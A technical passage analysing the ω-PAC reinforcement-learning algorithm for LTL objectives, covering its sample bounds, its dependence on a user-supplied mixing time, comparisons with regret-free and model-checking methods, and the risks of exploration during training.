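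The fourth power of 1/ε comes from the second term in the maximum, which at ε = 0.05 is about ten times the first. Perez and colleagues again use Hoeffding's inequality there, and it is wasteful for a coin that rarely lands heads. Strehl and colleagues use a sharper bound for R-MAX: if heads has probability q, then O((m/q) · ln(1/δ)) tosses are enough to see m heads with probability at least 1 − δ. With this bound, the same algorithm would need only

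Õ(|S|³|A|T³/ε³)

steps, which has the same power of 1/ε as their own bound for R-MAX. Wagner and colleagues point out that Perez and colleagues prove no lower bound, so it is unclear how much further the other factors could fall.

Theorem 2 limits the time the learner spends on poor policies, but not the time until ω-PAC stops. Suppose only one run in a billion reaches a certain state. The algorithm cannot stop until it has sampled that state k times, even if its policy has long been near-optimal. Theorem 1 requires only that the algorithm eventually stop, which happens with probability 1 once the problem with ties is resolved.

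Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that an agent could recognise when its model is good enough by bounding the probability of reaching unknown states. ω-PAC would likewise have a bounded running time if it stopped as soon as the probability, in its model, of reaching an unknown pair within T steps fell below 2ε. Until then, each run would reach an unknown pair with probability at least ε in the true environment, so the coin-toss argument would bound the total number of runs. By Lemma 5, the final policy would be 10ε-optimal.

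### Consistency with the impossibility theorems

The ω-PAC bound is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because the bound depends on T as well as on |S|, |A|, 1/ε and 1/δ. In the two-state example, C grows without limit as p approaches 0, as their theorem requires.

A bound that is polynomial in T can also be exponential in the number of states, even when no transition is rare. An example is a row of 21 cells in which each step moves the agent forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns it to the first cell, until it reaches the last cell and stays there. The agent needs 20 forward moves in a row to get there, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average, and T at ε = 0.05 is about 6.3 million. Each additional cell roughly doubles both numbers, while the smallest transition probability stays at 1/2.

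The user also has to supply T, or an upper bound on it, because k depends on it. The basic version of R-MAX has a similar requirement, since it takes the ε-return mixing time as an input. Brafman and Tennenholtz remove that requirement by running the algorithm with T = 1, then T = 2, and so on. Once T reaches the true mixing time, the agent earns nearly the best average reward from then on, but the revised algorithm never halts. Perez and colleagues give no version of ω-PAC that works without T.

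## What the guarantee costs and what it assures

### The gridworld and chain experiments

Perez and colleagues implemented ω-PAC in Mungojerrie and ran it on the grid with the trap. The product MDP has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19 at ε = 1/20. With δ = 1/10 and the value of k from Theorem 1, the algorithm ran for about 40 minutes on a laptop processor before stopping. Every policy they saw it return was optimal.

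The theory promises much less than this. For these settings, the formula for k gives

k = 12² × 19² × ln(960) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 71 million

samples for each of the 48 state-action pairs, or 3.4 billion in all. In exchange, the returned policy is within 6ε = 0.30 of the best one, with probability at least 0.9. If the best policy always succeeds, the theorem still allows ω-PAC to return one that fails in 30% of its runs.

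To be within 0.05 of the best, a user has to set ε to 1/120. A user who knows only that p_min is 0.2, as it is in this grid, has to take T from Lemma 1. The table shows how each change affects the worst-case numbers.

| Setting | T | Samples per pair (k) | Bound on steps with a policy that is not 9ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1/20, as in the experiment | 19 | 71 million | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| ε = 1/120, same T | 19 | 2.6 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
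| ε = 1/20, T from Lemma 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The second row is too low, because T also rises as ε falls. In the two-state example, lowering ε from 1/20 to 1/120 raises T by about 60%, which would multiply k by another 2.6.

A simulator can produce 71 million samples quickly, but a physical robot making one move per second would need more than two years to collect that many for a single pair, and about 109 years for all 48 pairs.

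The run must have taken far fewer steps than the bound in the first row, because taking 1.3 × 10¹³ steps in 40 minutes would require simulating more than five billion steps per second. Perez and colleagues conclude that their k may be needlessly large in practice. One reason, in the grid, is that Theorem 1 requires every transition probability to within ε/(|S|T), which is about 0.0002 here, although no possible transition has a probability below 0.2. Each action has at most three outcomes, so there are at most 144 transitions to find. If the user knows that p_min is 0.2, 33 samples of each state-action pair are enough to see all of them with probability 0.9.

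*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* points out that the set of states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1 depends only on which transitions exist, not on how likely they are. So the learner needs accurate probabilities only when even the best policy sometimes fails.

The second experiment varied k on a chain of eight states with two actions. One action moves along the chain, and the other reaches an accepting sink with probability 1/2^s in the s-th state. Perez and colleagues trained 20 policies at each value of k and plotted their satisfaction probabilities. A small k was usually enough. This agrees with the gridworld result, but 20 policies are too few to measure a failure rate closely, because a learner that failed 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 20 trials.

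Neither experiment tests how to find T, which is the hard part of using ω-PAC. Computing T exactly requires the transition probabilities that the learner is supposed to discover.

### What the user has to supply

Other PAC methods for LTL also need some information about the environment. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) classifies settings by how much of the environment is hidden. In a "grey box" setting, the user knows which transitions exist but not their probabilities. In a "black box" setting, the user doesn't know which transitions exist either, and typically supplies a lower bound on p_min instead.

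Perez and colleagues describe Fu and Topcu's 2014 grey-box algorithm as a PAC algorithm for LTL. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, say it handles only finite-horizon formulas, because its sample bound grows with the horizon's length.

In the same year, Brázdil and colleagues gave a black-box algorithm for reaching a goal and described how to extend it to LTL. The algorithm needs p_min and upper bounds on the numbers of states and actions. Kueffner and colleagues call the number of samples it takes "astronomical", even on toy examples. Voloshin and colleagues (2022) also use p_min, but their learner can sample from any state. Wagner and colleagues give its sample complexity as Õ(1/p_min + |S|²B/ε⁴) per state-action pair, where B is the transient time.

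| Method | Knowledge of the environment | Source of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Topcu | transition graph | runs |
| Brázdil and colleagues | p_min | runs |
| Voloshin and colleagues | p_min | generative model |
| ω-PAC | T | runs from the starting state |
| Majumdar and colleagues | p_min | runs from the starting state |
| Wagner and colleagues | B and the smallest probability inside end components | generative model |

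ω-PAC asks for less than Voloshin and colleagues in one respect, since few physical systems can start from an arbitrary state on request. But T is an awkward thing to ask for. An engineer can estimate p_min one component at a time, for example from the failure rate of a gripper or a valve. T depends on the whole environment and every positional policy at once. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* lists p_min and mixing times together as quantities that users typically do not know. Kueffner and colleagues add that a bound on the mixing time worked out in advance is exponential in the size of the MDP. The last row of the first table shows the same thing happening to T.

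For this reason, they say, the standard approach to a black box is to learn the graph first, using part of the permitted failure probability, and then treat the problem as a grey box. Their grey-box tool needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

More seriously, Kueffner and colleagues also claim that most earlier proofs in this area are invalid, including the one in the ω-PAC paper. The faulty methods compute confidence intervals, check whether they are narrow enough, and collect more data if they are not. Each check uses the full failure probability again, and the algorithm stops when the data happen to look favourable. An interval that is right 90% of the time at a fixed sample size may be right much less often when the data determine when to stop.

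ω-PAC estimates each pair once, from exactly k samples, with k fixed before training starts, so that description does not seem to fit it. The learner decides when to visit a pair, but this does not affect where the action leads, so the first k outcomes are still independent draws. The failure probability is divided among the pairs, and each share covers a single estimate.

### Comparison with regret-free learning

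Majumdar and colleagues bound a different quantity. In each episode i the learner follows some policy π_i, and the regret after K episodes is the total shortfall

R(K) = Σ (p* − p(π_i)), summed over i = 1, …, K.

Their algorithm keeps the regret to the order of √K with high probability, so the average regret per episode goes to zero as the number of episodes K grows. The algorithm is optimistic, like ω-PAC, but has no threshold. It keeps a range of plausible values for every transition probability, assumes the most favourable environment within those ranges, and narrows the ranges after each episode.

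They compared the two algorithms on a small grid with four open cells surrounded by walls. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent has to reach a goal without touching a wall, where it would be stuck. The average regret of their algorithm fell much faster than that of ω-PAC. They think this is because ω-PAC ignores what it has learned about a pair until it has all k samples, and this is a weakness of the threshold.

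The test assumed that the transition graph was known, which ω-PAC does not require. Majumdar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a user has to learn the graph only once for each system and can then reuse it for any formula. But the theoretical bound for learning it even once is very large. The agent has to reach every state, so their method runs a variant of ω-PAC once for each state as a target. A state may be reachable only with probability p_min^|S|, so they set the error below that value and apply Theorem 2 of the ω-PAC paper. They call the procedure polynomial, yet the resulting bound grows as 1/p_min^(4|S|). With five states and p_min = 0.01, that factor alone is 10⁴⁰.

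Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi also compared the theoretical bounds on grids with up to 16 cells per side, and the ω-PAC bound was tighter, especially on the larger grids. For T they used the number of states. This is too small for the larger grids, where a positional policy can send the agent around a loop through most of the cells, and two rounds take almost twice as many steps as there are states. A correct T would therefore have made the ω-PAC bound looser.

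The two guarantees are not interchangeable, however. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* objects that a regret-free learner may go on using non-optimal policies infinitely often. Even when average regret is low, the policy from a particular episode, such as the last one, may be far from optimal. A user who needs a single policy could pick one of the K policies at random, since its expected shortfall equals the average regret. ω-PAC instead bounds the shortfall of the policy it returns.

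The Boulder group's later work does not replace ω-PAC either. The average-reward method of Kazemi and colleagues learns in a single run without resets, and they prove that it converges, but they do not list a sample bound among their results. The method also covers fewer problems, because it requires an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other (or a slightly weaker condition), which rules out the grid with the trap. The objective must also be one that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, which rules out G safe.

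### When the supplied T is too small

Suppose that action b in the two-state example leaks with probability 10⁻⁷. At ε = 0.05 the true T is about 30 million, but the user believes that the environment settles quickly and enters T = 10. With δ = 0.1, the formula then gives

k = 2² × 10² × ln(80) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 350,000.

The learner tries b 350,000 times, and with probability 97% it never sees a leak. Both actions are then perfectly safe in its model. Every pair it can reach is known, so it stops normally and may return either action. If it returns b, the true satisfaction probability is 0, although the theorem seemed to guarantee at least 0.70. Under any tie-breaking rule, the learner goes wrong about 97% of the time either here or in the mirror-image environment, instead of the permitted 10%.

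Nothing in the output shows the mistake. A robot following the returned policy at one step per second would run for 116 days on average before the leak.

The proof still holds if T is overestimated, since a longer run also contains the required visits, but doubling T multiplies k by four and the bound in Theorem 2 by eight. If T is underestimated, the resulting certificate is meaningless.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that testing the policy after training runs into the same obstacle. They fix a policy and ask whether samples can establish that it reaches a target with probability 1. To prove this, they look for a ranking supermartingale, which gives every state a non-negative number that falls, on average, by at least a fixed amount at each step until the agent reaches the target. In a finite MDP, such a ranking exists exactly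 when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

In their counterexample, the agent waits in one state until a rare transition takes it to the target. Until that transition appears, the data look the same as in an environment where the target is unreachable and no ranking exists. If the transition has probability 10⁻⁷, any method that finds a correct ranking 90% of the time needs at least 23 million samples, and the number grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Checking a proposed ranking is no easier.

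Knowing p_min removes the obstacle. Akshay and colleagues then learn a model of the environment, compute the expected time to the target from each state, and show that these times are a valid ranking in the true environment if the model is accurate enough. A user who does not trust their T could therefore use p_min to check the policy, at least for this kind of objective, but would still be relying on a number that must be known in advance.

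Testing can support a weaker claim without any such number. If a policy runs for n steps in s₀ without a leak, the leak probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 30 million steps without a leak, it is below 10⁻⁷, and a mission of one million steps would then fail at most about 10% of the time. This may be all the user needs for a machine with a limited working life. The claim covers a finite horizon, and finite-horizon objectives were already PAC-learnable.

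### Other premises of the guarantee

Even with a correct T, the guarantee holds only if the environment is a finite MDP whose current state the agent can observe. If a robot's wheels slip more when its battery is low and the state does not include the battery level, the outcomes of an action depend on something outside the state, and k samples no longer estimate one fixed probability. Adding the battery level to the state solves this but makes |S| larger, and k grows with |S|². Ten sensors with ten readings each already give ten billion states, and taking the product with the automaton multiplies that number.

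The transition probabilities also have to stay the same. ω-PAC is especially vulnerable to changes because it discards every sample of a state-action pair after the k-th. If a joint wears out after that, further training will not correct the model's old estimate.

The labels and the formula have to be right too. If a faulty sensor reports s while the robot is somewhere else, the automaton advances and the product MDP records progress that has not happened. A formula can leave out something the designer cares about. The task G F s ∧ G F g does not mention collisions, so a policy that knocks over a shelf on every trip is optimal as long as the robot keeps reaching both places.

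The group's stated aims concern a narrower problem. Perez and colleagues acknowledge two US National Science Foundation grants, one of them Trivedi's CAREER award. According to its abstract, the other project aims to translate formulas into rewards faithfully, and proposes to measure the move into practice by the success of an open-source tool. Trivedi's public examples were also about badly chosen rewards. A faithful translation removes errors between the formula and the reward. ω-PAC avoids that step because it computes its policy from the formula's automaton. Neither approach can detect a difference between the formula and what the designer wanted.

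The agent has to be able to return to the starting state after every T steps, even from a trap. This is trivial in a simulator, but someone has to bring a physical robot back.

### Safety during training

The guarantee covers the policy that ω-PAC returns and limits how long the learner follows poor policies, but it does not limit the harm done during that time. Optimism leads the agent into danger because the agent treats unfamiliar actions as certain to succeed.

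In the grid, an action aimed at the trap from a neighbouring cell leads into it 40% of the time. If the final policy can pass through that cell, the stopping rule requires k samples of every action there. Sampling this one action k times therefore means about 29 million falls into the trap. Kueffner and colleagues acknowledge that their method also explores unsafe states. They refer readers who need safety during learning to other techniques, such as shielding, in which a separate program blocks actions that could break a safety rule.

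Training in a simulator avoids the damage, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator. It carries over to the real system only as far as the two have the same transition probabilities, and with an LTL objective, even a tiny difference can lead to complete failure. If the simulator's probabilities can be inspected, there is also no need to learn them, because a computer can find an optimal policy from them directly.
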